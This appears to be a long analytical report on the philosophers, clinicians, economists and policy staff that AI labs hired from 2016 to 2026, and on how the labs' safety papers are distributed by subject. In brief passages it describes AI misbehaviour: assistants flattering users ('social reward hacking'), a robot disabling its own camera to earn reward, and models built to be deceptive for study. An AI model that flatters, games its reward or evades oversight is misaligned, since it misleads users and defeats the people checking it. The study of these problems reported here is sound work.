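While the labs were advertising for security engineers and weapons experts, they were also hiring a small number of philosophers, who got far more press. The New York Times, The Economist, NPR and WIRED all covered the trend. One philosophy graduate, quoted in a Semafor note on WIRED's coverage, called this "probably the best time to be a philosopher since Aristotle". Benjamin Sutherland of The Economist told NPR that the philosophers hold fairly senior positions, but that he couldn't get good numbers on how many the labs had hired (transcript in WEKU, *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers to help develop their models*, 2026).

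### Counting the philosophers

The closest thing to a count is *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations* (2026), a list that Daily Nous, a news site for academic philosophers, published in March and updated in July. It lists four people at Anthropic: Amanda Askell, Joe Carlsmith, Ben Levinstein and Jackson Kernion. The update adds a fifth, Harvey Lederman, who was joining "to work on alignment and character" and planned to keep teaching at New York University. At Google DeepMind it lists Iason Gabriel, Adam Bales, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Arianna Manzini and Julia Haas, "and probably others". It lists nobody at OpenAI.

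The list is a minimum. In the comments, the philosopher David Chalmers added Geoff Keeling, who has a philosophy doctorate from Bristol and works on AI welfare at Google. Chalmers also added Heather Whitney, a research counsel at Anthropic who has completed everything for a philosophy doctorate except the dissertation. Someone coding staff by highest degree would probably put her under law. Henry Shevlin, who joined Google DeepMind in May 2026, isn't on the list even after the July update. NDTV's *Google DeepMind Hires 'Philosopher' To Work On Machine Consciousness* calls him a cognitive scientist, but Shevlin's CV (2026) lists a first degree in classics and a doctorate in philosophy. In June, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said of philosophers, "We've just hired a whole bunch of them", according to University of York's *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI* (2026),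 so Lederman was presumably not the only recent hire there.

Philosophers' share of the staff at Anthropic has almost certainly fallen, although the coverage gives the impression that their presence at the labs is growing. Two of the 24 early technical staff in Andy Jones's count had philosophy doctorates, probably Askell and Kernion, who are both authors on the company's first papers. The number has since risen to at least five, but the company has grown far faster.

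Anthropic's exact headcount hardly affects the result, because five people are less than 1% of any company with more than 500 employees. The table uses an assumed total of 2,000 employees, which is probably too low, and the 56% technical share that Wilmers and colleagues reported. It uses an assumed 200 safety staff, the minimum implied by what Anthropic told Axios.

| Group at Anthropic | Philosophers | Share |
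|---|---|---|
| 24 early technical staff | 2 | 8.3% |
| 200 safety staff (assumed) | 5 | 2.5% |
| 1,120 technical staff (assumed) | 5 | 0.45% |
| 2,000 employees (assumed) | 5 | 0.25% |

The third row is fairer to compare with the first than the last row is, because the early count left out non-technical staff and the whole company includes a large sales department. If philosophers had kept their 8.3% share, there would be about 93 of them among the 1,120 technical staff, and Daily Nous and its readers would have overlooked nearly 90. That is hard to believe, because academic philosophy is a small profession whose members read that site.

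Northeastern University's *Why big AI labs are hiring so many philosophers* repeats The Economist's comparison of 7% unemployment among people who studied computer science with 5.1% among those who studied philosophy. A few dozen jobs at AI labs can't have moved a national rate, so the comparison isn't evidence about the labs. A commenter on Daily Nous' *NYT* (2026), a post about the New York Times article, wrote that the newspaper had started with undergraduate majors and then discussed only people with doctorates. Under the original list, a reader finishing a doctorate in AI ethics wrote that most positions at AI firms required programming experience he didn't have.

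Some philosophers work for the labs without appearing in any staff count. The philosopher Samuel Elgin said he does light consulting for AI firms, though the programming is completely beyond him. He gives a model a dilemma, usually a moral one, asks what people ought to do and why, attacks the weak points in its answer, and writes up how well it reasoned.

### Claude's constitution

A few philosophers can have a large influence at a lab, because engineers can train a model on a text that one person wrote. The best example is Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic explains how it wants the model to behave. Askell is its primary author, and Carlsmith and Chris Olah wrote parts of it.

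Anthropic had used lists of principles since it introduced constitutional AI in 2022, but the constitution it published in January 2026 contains much more explanation of the reasons behind them. An article from the University of Dundee, where Askell studied philosophy, calls this an Aristotelian gambit. If a developer tells a model always to give distressed users a fixed list of support services, the model will do so even when those services are useless to them. It may also infer from the instruction that it is the kind of agent that follows procedures instead of paying attention to the person it's talking to. A model that understands why the rule exists should cope better with cases the developer didn't foresee.

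Whether this works depends on how models learn, which philosophers can't settle by argument. Engineers would have to train some models on bare rules and others on rules with reasons, then compare them in unfamiliar situations. The Aristotelian approach also has a drawback, because judgment is harder to check than obedience. An auditor can easily count how often a model gave out the list of services, but would need an expert to say whether it gave a particular person good advice.

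Sutherland described the same model differently, telling NPR that Claude is "obsessed with honesty." He took this as a sign of deontology, the view that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences. He contrasted it with consequentialism, under which a self-driving car that must crash should hit one person rather than a family of five. He expects deontology to gain ground in AI because laws also forbid acts regardless of the outcome the person wanted.

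Both descriptions fit part of the document, which treats honesty as close to an absolute rule but leaves most other things to the model's judgment. But Sutherland's evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. A model might keep using the word "honest" because of how it learned to write, and someone who wanted to know whether it told the truth would have to check its answers.

Anthropic's constitution is the clearest case of a named non-engineer shaping how a lab's model behaves, because it is a published text with a known author and Anthropic uses it in training. Aziz Huq, who teaches constitutional law at the University of Chicago, has objected to AI companies' use of words like "constitution". A national constitution binds the people who govern under it, while Anthropic wrote this one and can rewrite it.

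### Assistants and machine minds at Google DeepMind

Gabriel, a political philosopher, joined DeepMind in 2017, when AI safety and AI ethics were separate camps. For a time he was the only philosopher at any of the leading labs, according to a Guardian profile that The Next Web's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind* summarises. In a 2020 paper he tried to bring the camps together by separating the problem of getting a machine to follow a set of values from the problem of choosing those values when people deeply disagree about them. He thought the second problem was even harder.

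Gabriel and his team later wrote a 267-page report on AI assistants that treated alignment as a relationship between four parties: the AI system, its user, its developer and society. If alignment only meant pleasing the user, an assistant could succeed by flattering people, which Gabriel calls "social reward hacking". Like the cleaning robot that switches off its own camera in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the flattering assistant gets a good rating without doing its job. Because the report's definition includes society, an assistant that serves its user well by deceiving someone else isn't aligned either.

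Google trains its models not to pretend to be people, and the Guardian partly credits Gabriel's work for this. The connection between his work and the rule is weaker than in Askell's case, because many people outside Google had argued for the same rule and Google might have adopted it anyway.

Sutherland also told NPR that philosophers write Google's AI Principles. But the most controversial change to them, dropping the promise not to use AI for weapons, came in a February 2025 post by Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, who trained in neuroscience and robotics.

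Shevlin works on machine minds, relationships between people and AI, and how advanced AI could help people flourish. He remains an associate director at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Google had already given him $50,000 in 2022 for work on language models and empathy. Like Lederman, he has an academic job to fall back on, which might make him freer to disagree with his employer. He could also be counted as both an employee and an outside academic.

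Part of his work overlaps with research on AI welfare, which asks whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally. Keeling works on this at Google, and Robert Long and Patrick Butlin at Eleos AI, a nonprofit that Long runs. Readers of Daily Nous argued about a passage on Long in the New York Times article. One took Long to be saying that people who never respond to chatbots with care risk a "coarsening of our hearts", and objected that nobody can empathise with something that has no consciousness. The reader thought the greater danger was that people would stop needing each other, and cited a survey in which 35% of children and teenagers said talking to a chatbot felt like talking to a real friend.

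Another reader answered with Kant, who thought that people have no duties to animals but that cruelty to them is wrong because it corrupts the cruel person. That argument applies whether or not the machine is conscious, but it depends on the claim that insulting a chatbot makes someone nastier to humans, which a psychologist could test. Psychologists and psychiatrists who advise the labs have mostly had the opposite worry, that users care about chatbots too much.

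### Economists

OpenAI appointed Ronnie Chatterji, a Duke business professor who had worked in the US government, as its first chief economist in October 2024. Anthropic set up an advisory council of outside economists the following spring. Irving and Askell had wanted economists to join other social scientists in running experiments on human judges, but the labs now mainly use economists to study how AI affects jobs and growth.

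Google DeepMind publishes some of this work through the DeepMind Institute, a collection of essays on artificial general intelligence. In the introduction, Shane Legg, Manyika and Hassabis call for interdisciplinary thinking. DeepMind made much the same call in 2017, when Manyika was one of the six unpaid fellows of DeepMind Ethics & Society. In one essay, Julian Jacobs and the economist Alex Imas evaluate eleven policies that governments could use if AI disrupts the economy. In another, Stephen Cave, a philosopher who directs the Cambridge centre where Shevlin works, proposes a "pragmatic utopianism" that draws on the disasters of the twentieth century.

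Neither essay is about how Google should train or release a model. Economists may well affect what a lab tells governments, but they have less opportunity than Askell or Gabriel to change the product.

### Clinicians and the wellbeing council

OpenAI turned to clinicians as reports accumulated that ChatGPT had harmed vulnerable users. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September and announced a council of outside experts on October 14 (*Expert Council on Well-Being and AI*, 2025). It said it had started consulting many of them informally earlier that year, so the lawsuit may have sped up the council's creation rather than caused it. By February 2026 a court had grouped mental health cases against OpenAI into one proceeding in California, and the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more.

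The council began with eight members, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI*. OpenAI's announcement now lists six:

| Council member | Background that OpenAI gives |
|---|---|
| David Bickham | Research on young people's social media use |
| Mathilde Cerioli | Doctorate in cognitive neuroscience, master's in psychology |
| Munmun De Choudhury | Professor of interactive computing |
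| Tracy Dennis-Tiwary | Professor of psychology |
| David Mohr | Research on technology for treating depression and anxiety |
| Robert K. Ross | Former paediatrician, public health |

Only Ross has a medical degree, and none of the six descriptions mentions suicide prevention, although the best-known lawsuit centred on suicide. OpenAI chose several members for their knowledge of children and adolescents.

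The council's members advise OpenAI but don't work there and can't block anything. OpenAI wrote, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." Psychiatrists, psychologists, paediatricians and crisis specialists from OpenAI's Global Physician Network are also outsiders, but they do more hands-on work. They help write the rules for ChatGPT's behaviour and test how it responds.

OpenAI has at least one psychiatrist on its staff, Declan Grabb. Its event page *AI in Clinical Mental Health* describes him as a researcher in Safety Systems, so a count based on job titles would miss him. Counting from announcements instead would include the council and greatly overstate the number of psychologists on OpenAI's staff.

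The council's influence on small decisions is fairly well documented, though only by OpenAI. Individual members helped the company decide which parental controls to build first and how to tell parents that their child might be in distress, and their comments changed the tone of those messages. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) announced a feature, developed with the council and the physicians, that lets adults choose a trusted contact for OpenAI to notify if the user may need support. It also described new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, since a model could respond well to one worrying message and still respond badly over a long conversation. The company didn't say which expert had proposed any of this.

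OpenAI's response to a distressed user is partly to bring in another person, while Anthropic's constitution relies on the model's judgment in the conversation. OpenAI was facing lawsuits and had a huge number of teenage users, which would have pushed any company towards alerts for parents, so the difference may not be due only to the clinicians at OpenAI and the philosopher at Anthropic.

### Adult mode

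The council's hardest test was a plan to let ChatGPT write erotica for adults. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced it on X hours after the company introduced the council, without warning his staff. When people objected, he replied that OpenAI wasn't the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, Fortune).

OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026. It had already told the members it would go ahead when they objected, and all of them opposed the plan, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They argued that erotica from a chatbot could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would find ways to access it. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT,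 warned that the company might create a "sexy suicide coach".

The error rate of OpenAI's age detection system supported the members' point about minors. The system at times mistook about 12% of minors for adults, and about 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week. If the error rate held for all of them, the system would classify about 12 million minors as adults. OpenAI's employees had also raised concerns about compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme content, and users giving up on human relationships.

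In early March OpenAI postponed the launch, saying it wanted to focus on other products and that internal concerns and technical problems had played a part. It still intended to release the feature, but later that month it shelved the plan with no release date. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) lists the advisers among those who pushed back, while Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* emphasises investors and employees. OpenAI now wanted to wait for long-term research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*.

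The council got the result it wanted, but its January objection clearly wasn't enough to produce it. OpenAI was having trouble training models to write erotica after years of training them to avoid it, and it still had to block illegal material. It was also cutting back more generally, and in the same week it shut down its video app, Sora, and lost a planned $1 billion investment from Disney. Any of these could have stopped the project without the psychologists' objection.

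The council may have had more influence through the newspapers than in the meeting. The Wall Street Journal published its account after the first postponement but before OpenAI shelved the plan, so investors could read that the company's own experts unanimously opposed the product. Outsiders can't tell how much this mattered to the investors.

### The charge of ethics-washing

Critics accuse the labs of "ethics-washing", which means hiring ethicists to look responsible without letting them change much. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* reports that this suspicion is growing. A reader of Daily Nous who had worked in health insurance worried that philosophers might just help companies get the public to accept their products.

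Some evidence suggests that these hires help the labs' reputations. Google's *Thinking through the ethics of AI assistants with Iason Gabriel* (2025) is an interview on the site for its office software, and opens with a list of new Google products that can act on a user's behalf. OpenAI could point to its council on the day Altman announced erotica. But a hire can be useful and also improve a company's image, so the publicity doesn't show that the work is a sham.

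A better test is whether a lab follows the advice when doing so costs money. Changing the tone of a message to parents costs almost nothing. Dropping erotica meant giving up a feature that Altman had suggested would bring growth and revenue, and OpenAI initially overruled its advisers on it. Claude's constitution is harder to judge, because a model that refuses to tell comforting lies might lose some users and win others, and Anthropic hasn't published an estimate of either.

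The labs mostly defend themselves by saying they need the expertise. Legg, Manyika and Hassabis write that understanding what advanced AI means for humanity urgently requires several disciplines. Helen King, who sets Google DeepMind's strategy for responsible AI, made a more modest claim to the Guardian. She compared the work to making a knife, whose maker can't control how people use it but can cover the blade and warn them. The comparison fits warnings and filters, but it leaves out the decision whether to sell the product, which the critics want ethicists to influence.

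OpenAI has made the largest claim about using philosophers but has the fewest on staff. Altman said the company had used "hundreds of moral philosophers" in designing ChatGPT's rules. The Week writes that OpenAI "employed" them, but nearly all must have been outside consultants, since Daily Nous couldn't find one on its staff. Consulting hundreds of philosophers could still improve the rules, but outsiders would not be present when the company decided whether to follow their advice.

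Chloé Bakalar, a political theorist who had been Meta's chief ethicist, joined OpenAI in August 2025 and became its head of ethics. She left within a year, one of several prominent departures that summer, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* (2026). Kanchwala writes in *Who Is Chloe Bakalar?* (2026) that Bakalar was reportedly OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist and that the company had not named a replacement.

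## Policy staff, from governance researchers to government affairs, 2016 to 2026

OpenAI's first policy staff were mostly researchers, and those whose academic backgrounds are public had all studied different subjects. Its best-known policy recruits since 2024 include a former Army secretary, a White House adviser and a lawyer from Bill Clinton's White House. This shift from research to government experience is much weaker at DeepMind, which put a former political adviser in charge of policy in 2016.

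### Three jobs called policy

Governance researchers study what rules should apply to AI, and they usually publish their work. Other policy staff write the lab's rules for what customers may do with its models. The chemist Anthropic wanted as a "policy manager" for explosives would belong to this second group. Government-affairs staff deal with officials and legislators, and some lobby for or against particular laws.

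About 14% of the labs' postings on the 80,000 Hours board were tagged as needing policy skills, but the tag covers all three jobs, so it can't be used to tell which of them grew. No public count separates them. Lobbying is the easiest to track because US law requires companies to disclose what they spend on it. The only evidence for the other two jobs comes from team announcements and individual careers.

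### OpenAI's policy researchers

Jack Clark, a former reporter, was OpenAI's first policy director. His title was "Strategy and Communications Director" when he testified to a congressional subcommittee in 2018 about ethics, jobs, and the measurement and forecasting of AI (Clark, 2018, *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*). By the time he testified to another committee in 2019, his title was "Policy Director".

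The academic backgrounds of four of his colleagues from around that time are public. Miles Brundage completed a doctorate in the human and social dimensions of science and technology at Arizona State University in 2019, according to *Dr. Miles Brundage*, a profile from CNAS, a Washington think tank. Amanda Askell wrote her philosophy thesis at New York University on infinite ethics, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Amanda Askell*. Irene Solaiman has a master's in public policy from Harvard, according to her OECD profile, *Irene Solaiman*. Cullen O'Keefe graduated from Harvard Law School in May 2019 and started at OpenAI that August, according to his 2020 internet forum post, *I'm Cullen O'Keefe, a Policy Researcher at OpenAI, AMA*. He and Askell both had the job title of research scientist.

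If Clark is counted under journalism, these five people come from five different fields, so their diversity index is 1 − 5 × 0.2² = 0.80, the highest possible for a group of five. Anthropic's first 12 technical staff with doctorates scored 0.40. If Brundage and Solaiman are both counted under social science, the index falls to 0.72. The team had other members, some of whom may have studied computer science.

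Clark hired for this variety. He looked for an "idiosyncratic specialism", such as the geopolitics of computing power or how image and text models represent different groups, and didn't mind whether a candidate had a doctorate or no degree. But he insisted that candidates be familiar with the technology, because policy staff worked alongside the engineers. During 2019 they helped decide how to release GPT-2, a language model whose larger versions OpenAI at first held back for fear of misuse.

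The team therefore did some of all three jobs. It advised the company on its own conduct, Clark testified to Congress, and several members published research. Askell and Brundage wrote a paper on cooperation between AI developers with Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, according to Girl Geek X's *Amanda Askell*. They studied a collective action problem. Every developer might prefer that all of them test their systems carefully, but one that does so alone may lose customers to less careful competitors. They looked for ways to make cooperation the better choice for each company.

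On the day OpenAI announced GPT-2, Clark, Brundage and Askell appeared together on the 80,000 Hours podcast, in an episode titled *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*. One question was how much of AI policy work was still figuring out what should be done, rather than trying to change anything. Clark and Askell later left OpenAI to help build Anthropic, while Brundage stayed and led policy research.

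### The heads of policy

| Lab | Head of policy | Training | Previous employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Jack Clark, policy director by 2019 | Journalism (no degree found) | Bloomberg |
| OpenAI | Irene Solaiman, public policy lead, dates not established | Public policy | Harvard (fellowship) |
| OpenAI | Anna Makanju, by 2023 | Not established | Facebook |
| OpenAI | Chris Lehane, since 2024 | Law | Haun Ventures, an investment firm |
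| DeepMind | Verity Harding, from 2016 | History | Google |
| DeepMind | Jennifer Bernal, acting, dates not established | Not established | Google |
| DeepMind | Nicklas Lundblad, by 2023 | Doctorate, field not established | Stripe |
| DeepMind | Owen Larter, start date not established | Not established | Microsoft |
| Anthropic | Jack Clark, 2021 to 2026 | Journalism (no degree found) | OpenAI |
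| Anthropic | Sarah Heck, since 2026 | Not established | Stripe |

The table has gaps, especially at OpenAI between Clark's departure and Lehane's arrival. The field of study is known for only four of the nine people, and none of them studied computer science.

All four of DeepMind's policy heads came from technology companies, at least three of them from policy jobs. Bernal had handled media and intellectual property policy for Google (*Jennifer Bernal*, OECD profile). Lundblad had spent 13 years at Google before he ran technology policy at the payments company Stripe (*Nicklas Lundblad*, OECD). Larter worked at Microsoft for 11 years and developed its frontier AI policy team (*Owen Larter*, Ditchley Foundation). Lobbyists may have replaced researchers at OpenAI, but they did not in the top policy job at DeepMind.

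DeepMind's governance researchers worked under Iason Gabriel, whose group studied values and AI assistants, and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who had founded a centre for AI governance at Oxford and joined DeepMind in 2021. Séb Krier, who leads policy development, is a lawyer who headed regulation at the British government's Office for Artificial Intelligence, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Séb Krier*.

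More recently, Tom Lue has overseen much of this work as head of DeepMind's legal, public policy, and frontier safety and governance teams, according to Stanford University's *Tom Lue*. He studied at Harvard Law School (American Law Institute's *Thomas S. Lue*) and was acting general counsel of the White House budget office. He therefore oversees both some of the people who assess DeepMind's models and the people who represent the company to governments.

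### Former officials

OpenAI's hires have been the most conspicuous. Dean Ball, a main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, joined in July 2026. In September the company announced three state policy hires. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) introduced them by their political ties. Jessica Schumer, the daughter of the Senate's Democratic leader, was chief of staff at Barack Obama's Council of Economic Advisers and then led Amazon's public policy work in New York. Caulder Harvill-Childs worked for the Republican speaker of Georgia's House and then for Meta. Thomas MacLellan spent over twenty years in cybersecurity and public policy, at the National Governors Association and several security companies.

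The article lists eight past employers for the three but no degrees, whereas profiles of the 2019 team gave thesis topics. The early researchers' training is therefore much easier to trace than that of later staff, and most of the missing values in a ten-year count would be in the later years.

OpenAI wanted people who know particular states because of Lehane's strategy, which he calls "reverse federalism". Congress hasn't managed to pass technology laws, so OpenAI tries to get large states to adopt similar rules, which then work as a national standard. Axios credits the company with influencing the AI transparency laws of California and New York. A researcher in 2019 could have proposed a transparency law, but probably couldn't have got it through New York's legislature.

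AI labs have made similar hires in Britain. City AM's *Why Westminster’s finest keep ending up on Big Tech’s payroll* reports that Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister, advises Anthropic and that his former chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, is the company's external affairs chief. George Osborne, a former chancellor, works for OpenAI.

Google's job advertisements are consistent with this. *Executive Policy Engagement Lead, DeepMind* (2026) requires ten years in public policy, government affairs or "executive engagement", and a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience. A record in AI policy is preferred but not required. O'Keefe joined OpenAI, which required technical familiarity in 2019, three months after law school. The companies and jobs differ, but a recent graduate with an original idea would not have qualified for the Google job.

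Some government-affairs work is also close to sales. Larter's team runs partnerships that help countries adopt AI faster in their public services. Google DeepMind advertised for a *Head of Frontier Policy Partnerships* to lead this work as a new function, which suggests that it had no separate team before.

### Lobbying

Anthropic and OpenAI reported record federal lobbying spending in the first quarter of 2026, at $1.6 million and $1 million respectively (Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026)). The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) reports that both broke those records the next quarter. The half-year totals below come from the Financial Times, as reported in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* (in Norwegian).

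| Company | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 | First half | Change on first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.6m | $1.97m | $3.53m | Nearly tripled |
| OpenAI | $1.0m | $1.2m | $2.22m | Nearly doubled |
| Google | about $2.9m | $3.57m | about $6.5m | Roughly level |

Google's first-quarter figure is calculated from the 25% rise that The Next Web reports. Google still spends more on lobbying than the other two combined, but its total covers taxes and trade as well as AI, and there is no separate figure for DeepMind. Anthropic spent more in six months than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Its lobbyists worked on subjects including export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards.

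Lobbying spending kept rising in the third quarter. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the watchdog group POGO, puts the combined total for OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at about $7.5 million, up 23% from the second quarter. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but The Next Web's figures for the same three companies add up to $4.4 million. The two sources are therefore not directly comparable, possibly because POGO counted the fees of outside lobbying firms differently.

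These disclosures leave out state lobbying, where OpenAI is concentrating, and everything in London and Brussels. They also measure spending, some of which goes to outside firms, so a doubled budget doesn't necessarily mean twice the staff. Still, lobbying is the only policy job whose growth is well documented, and it grew very fast.

### Research teams that closed, moved or reappeared

Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years. He had been running AGI Readiness, a team that advised on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence. OpenAI disbanded the team. Its economists moved under Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist, and its other members joined other teams, Quartz reported.

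He said he left for independence and the freedom to publish (Rafieyan, in *Another safety researcher is leaving OpenAI*). Fortune (2024) reports that he wanted to continue his work "with fewer constraints". He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for artificial general intelligence, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. The company said it supported his decision to do policy research outside industry.

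Reassigning people doesn't necessarily preserve their research. One of Brundage's colleagues, who had worked on tests for dangerous capabilities and the possible sentience of AI systems, resigned soon after the team closed. She wrote in a farewell message that she was grateful OpenAI had supported "slightly weird" policy research, but no longer saw a place for herself doing it there.

In March 2025 Brundage accused OpenAI of "rewriting history" about GPT-2 in a new account of its approach to safety. He argued that the approach favoured releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). He had worked on the GPT-2 release, so he was well placed to dispute the account but also inclined to defend the original decision. He probably would not have published the same criticism while he was an employee.

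OpenAI started a similar team, Ball's Strategic Futures, about twenty months after closing AGI Readiness. In *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*, Dina (2026) reports that the team studies the risks of the most advanced models, their effects on jobs, and how labs, governments and society should relate to each other. Dina describes Ball as a policy operator rather than a researcher, which is a little unfair because he was a fellow at a university think tank before he went to the White House. He reports to OpenAI's chief strategy officer.

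Anthropic has instead separated research from government affairs. Early in 2026 it put its Frontier Red Team, Societal Impacts and Economic Research groups into a new Anthropic Institute under Clark, and put Heck in charge of the public policy team. The Institute began with around 30 people, according to The Decoder. Its first hires included Anton Korinek, an economics professor on leave from the University of Virginia; Matt Botvinick, a neuroscientist and former Google DeepMind research director, hired to work on AI and the rule of law; and Zoë Hitzig, who had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI. Heck's team works on subjects where Anthropic says it already has "defined priorities and perspectives", such as export controls and electricity prices.

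In 2024, Google moved responsible AI teams from its research division into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled" (Google's *Building for our AI future*). In August 2026, it planned to move a responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into global affairs, the division that handles lobbying (DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026)). It isn't clear how many of them had joined DeepMind in the 2024 transfer.

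This team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied the psychological effects of chatbots, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. Some members feared the move would weaken their independence and their ability to spot risks in new models. Google presented it as part of integrating DeepMind with the rest of the company. If the 2024 argument for being close to the models was right, the 2026 move has a drawback, even if it improves coordination.

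### Papers, memos and influence

The public output has changed along with the staff, at least at OpenAI. In 2019 its policy team worked with a law professor to write about cooperation between rival developers. In early November 2026, OpenAI's *Global Affairs* page led with a standard for AI infrastructure and a "Grid Protectors Program". *OpenAI’s policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Lehane was also circulating a memo that set five tests on AI for the 2028 election and compared support for a moratorium on data centres to the 2002 vote for the Iraq war. The evidence for this change in output is a few examples, because nobody has counted policy papers against position papers year by year. The labs' economists also still publish research.

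The labs argue that officials are worth hiring because they know how governments work. When OpenAI appointed Dan Driscoll, the former Army secretary, as a counsellor in November 2026, it said he would help its teams understand what national security institutions need. This is plausible, and Irving and Askell made much the same argument for psychologists, who had experience that the machine learning researchers lacked. The state laws are some evidence that experienced people get results for OpenAI, though that doesn't mean the laws are good.

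Critics object that AI companies now benefit from that experience. Matt Clifford helped shape the British government's plan for a home-grown AI industry before he became Anthropic's managing director of international affairs. openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* argues that British startups will have to compete against the man who was meant to champion them. In POGO's article, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety nonprofit, says that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". His claim is too strong, because some companies favour more oversight, according to the same article.

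The complaint about lost research is more serious, but it applies mainly to OpenAI. Anthropic's Institute is an interdisciplinary research group inside a lab, and the company has promised that it will report candidly. It can also use information that only the models' developers have. Brundage now runs a nonprofit that works on outside audits of AI companies, and he can publish what he likes about them. But his auditors will need the labs' permission to see the models, unless a law gives them access.

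## What the labs' safety research covered and what it left out

Published papers show what the labs' safety researchers worked on, except for work the labs didn't release. Two studies have sorted those papers by subject, and two others have measured how separate safety research is from AI ethics. None of the four recorded authors' academic backgrounds, so they can show gaps in the research but can't link those gaps to the researchers' degrees.

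### Eighty papers from three labs

Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. They drew up a list of eleven approaches to safety from existing research agendas, read each paper's title and abstract, and filed the paper under the approach that fitted best. A fault in their code had excluded some papers from the first version of the study. The corrected version of September 2024 gives these counts:

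| Approach | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Better human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% |
| Tests for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking | 3 | 4% |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% |
| Control of untrusted models | 0 | 0% |

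Of the 80 papers, 50 are on feedback or interpretability. The feedback category includes learning from human ratings, constitutional AI, debate, and the Superalignment team's experiment with weak supervisors. Robustness research tries to keep a system working on unusual or hostile inputs. A model organism is a simple model that researchers have deliberately given a fault, such as deceptiveness, to study it the way biologists study disease in mice.

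Anthropic produced most of the interpretability papers. Delaney and colleagues write that it produced 12 of the 17, but their own table lists 19, so the 17 is probably left over from the uncorrected version.

The zero for multi-agent safety is misleading. This field studies what can go wrong when several AI systems interact. In the "flash crash" of 2010, for example, trading programs reacted to one another in ways that helped to briefly wipe roughly a trillion dollars off the stock market, though nobody had designed them to do that. DeepMind had a team working on game theory and interactions between agents, and its researchers had built Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation. The search missed this work because the first author worked elsewhere, DeepMind's website didn't link to the paper, or the title lacked the right keywords.

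Delaney and colleagues cite four such papers from 2022 and 2023. If they had included all four, multi-agent safety would have had 4 of 84 papers, more than power-seeking or honesty. A few papers can change the order of the smaller categories, so only the broad pattern at the top of the table is reliable.

The study also covers a narrower range of risks than its title suggests. Delaney and colleagues looked for research on building models that won't cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They left out work on stereotypes, hate speech and personal privacy, and work on protecting models from theft. Their table therefore shows which approaches to catastrophic risk the labs published least about, but not whether the labs neglected discrimination, for example. A lab may also have done work on an approach without publishing it.

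### Medicine, finance and persuasion

Strauss and colleagues included research on products already in use. They started with 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (the three labs, Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. They used a keyword search and then a language model to identify 1,178 as safety research, and a language model to assign each to one of eight categories.

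The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models, while research on ethics and bias came mainly from universities. Testing was mostly done before release. By a rough estimate, only 15% to 35% of the testing papers dealt in any depth with systems that people were using, and university papers were no more likely to do so than company papers.

Most of the study's figures use fractional authorship, which divides credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. For example, suppose a paper with 200 citations has five authors, two at OpenAI and one each at Stanford, MIT and a hospital. OpenAI gets 0.4 of the paper and 80 citations, while Stanford and MIT each get 0.2 and 40 citations. The study leaves out the hospital's 0.2 because it doesn't track hospitals. The paper therefore adds 0.4 to the companies' total and 0.4 to the universities' total.

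Under the first-author rule that Delaney and colleagues used, the same paper would usually count in full for OpenAI or not at all. Fractional counting is fairer to large collaborations, but it gives a lab little credit for helping outsiders.

Strauss and colleagues then searched for papers on subjects where mistakes could do serious harm. They found the equivalent of 67 company papers out of 1,527, or 4%, and 217 university papers out of 3,578, or 6%. The shares in this table follow from the same totals:

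| Subject | Company papers | Share | University papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 | 0.6% | 53 | 1.5% |
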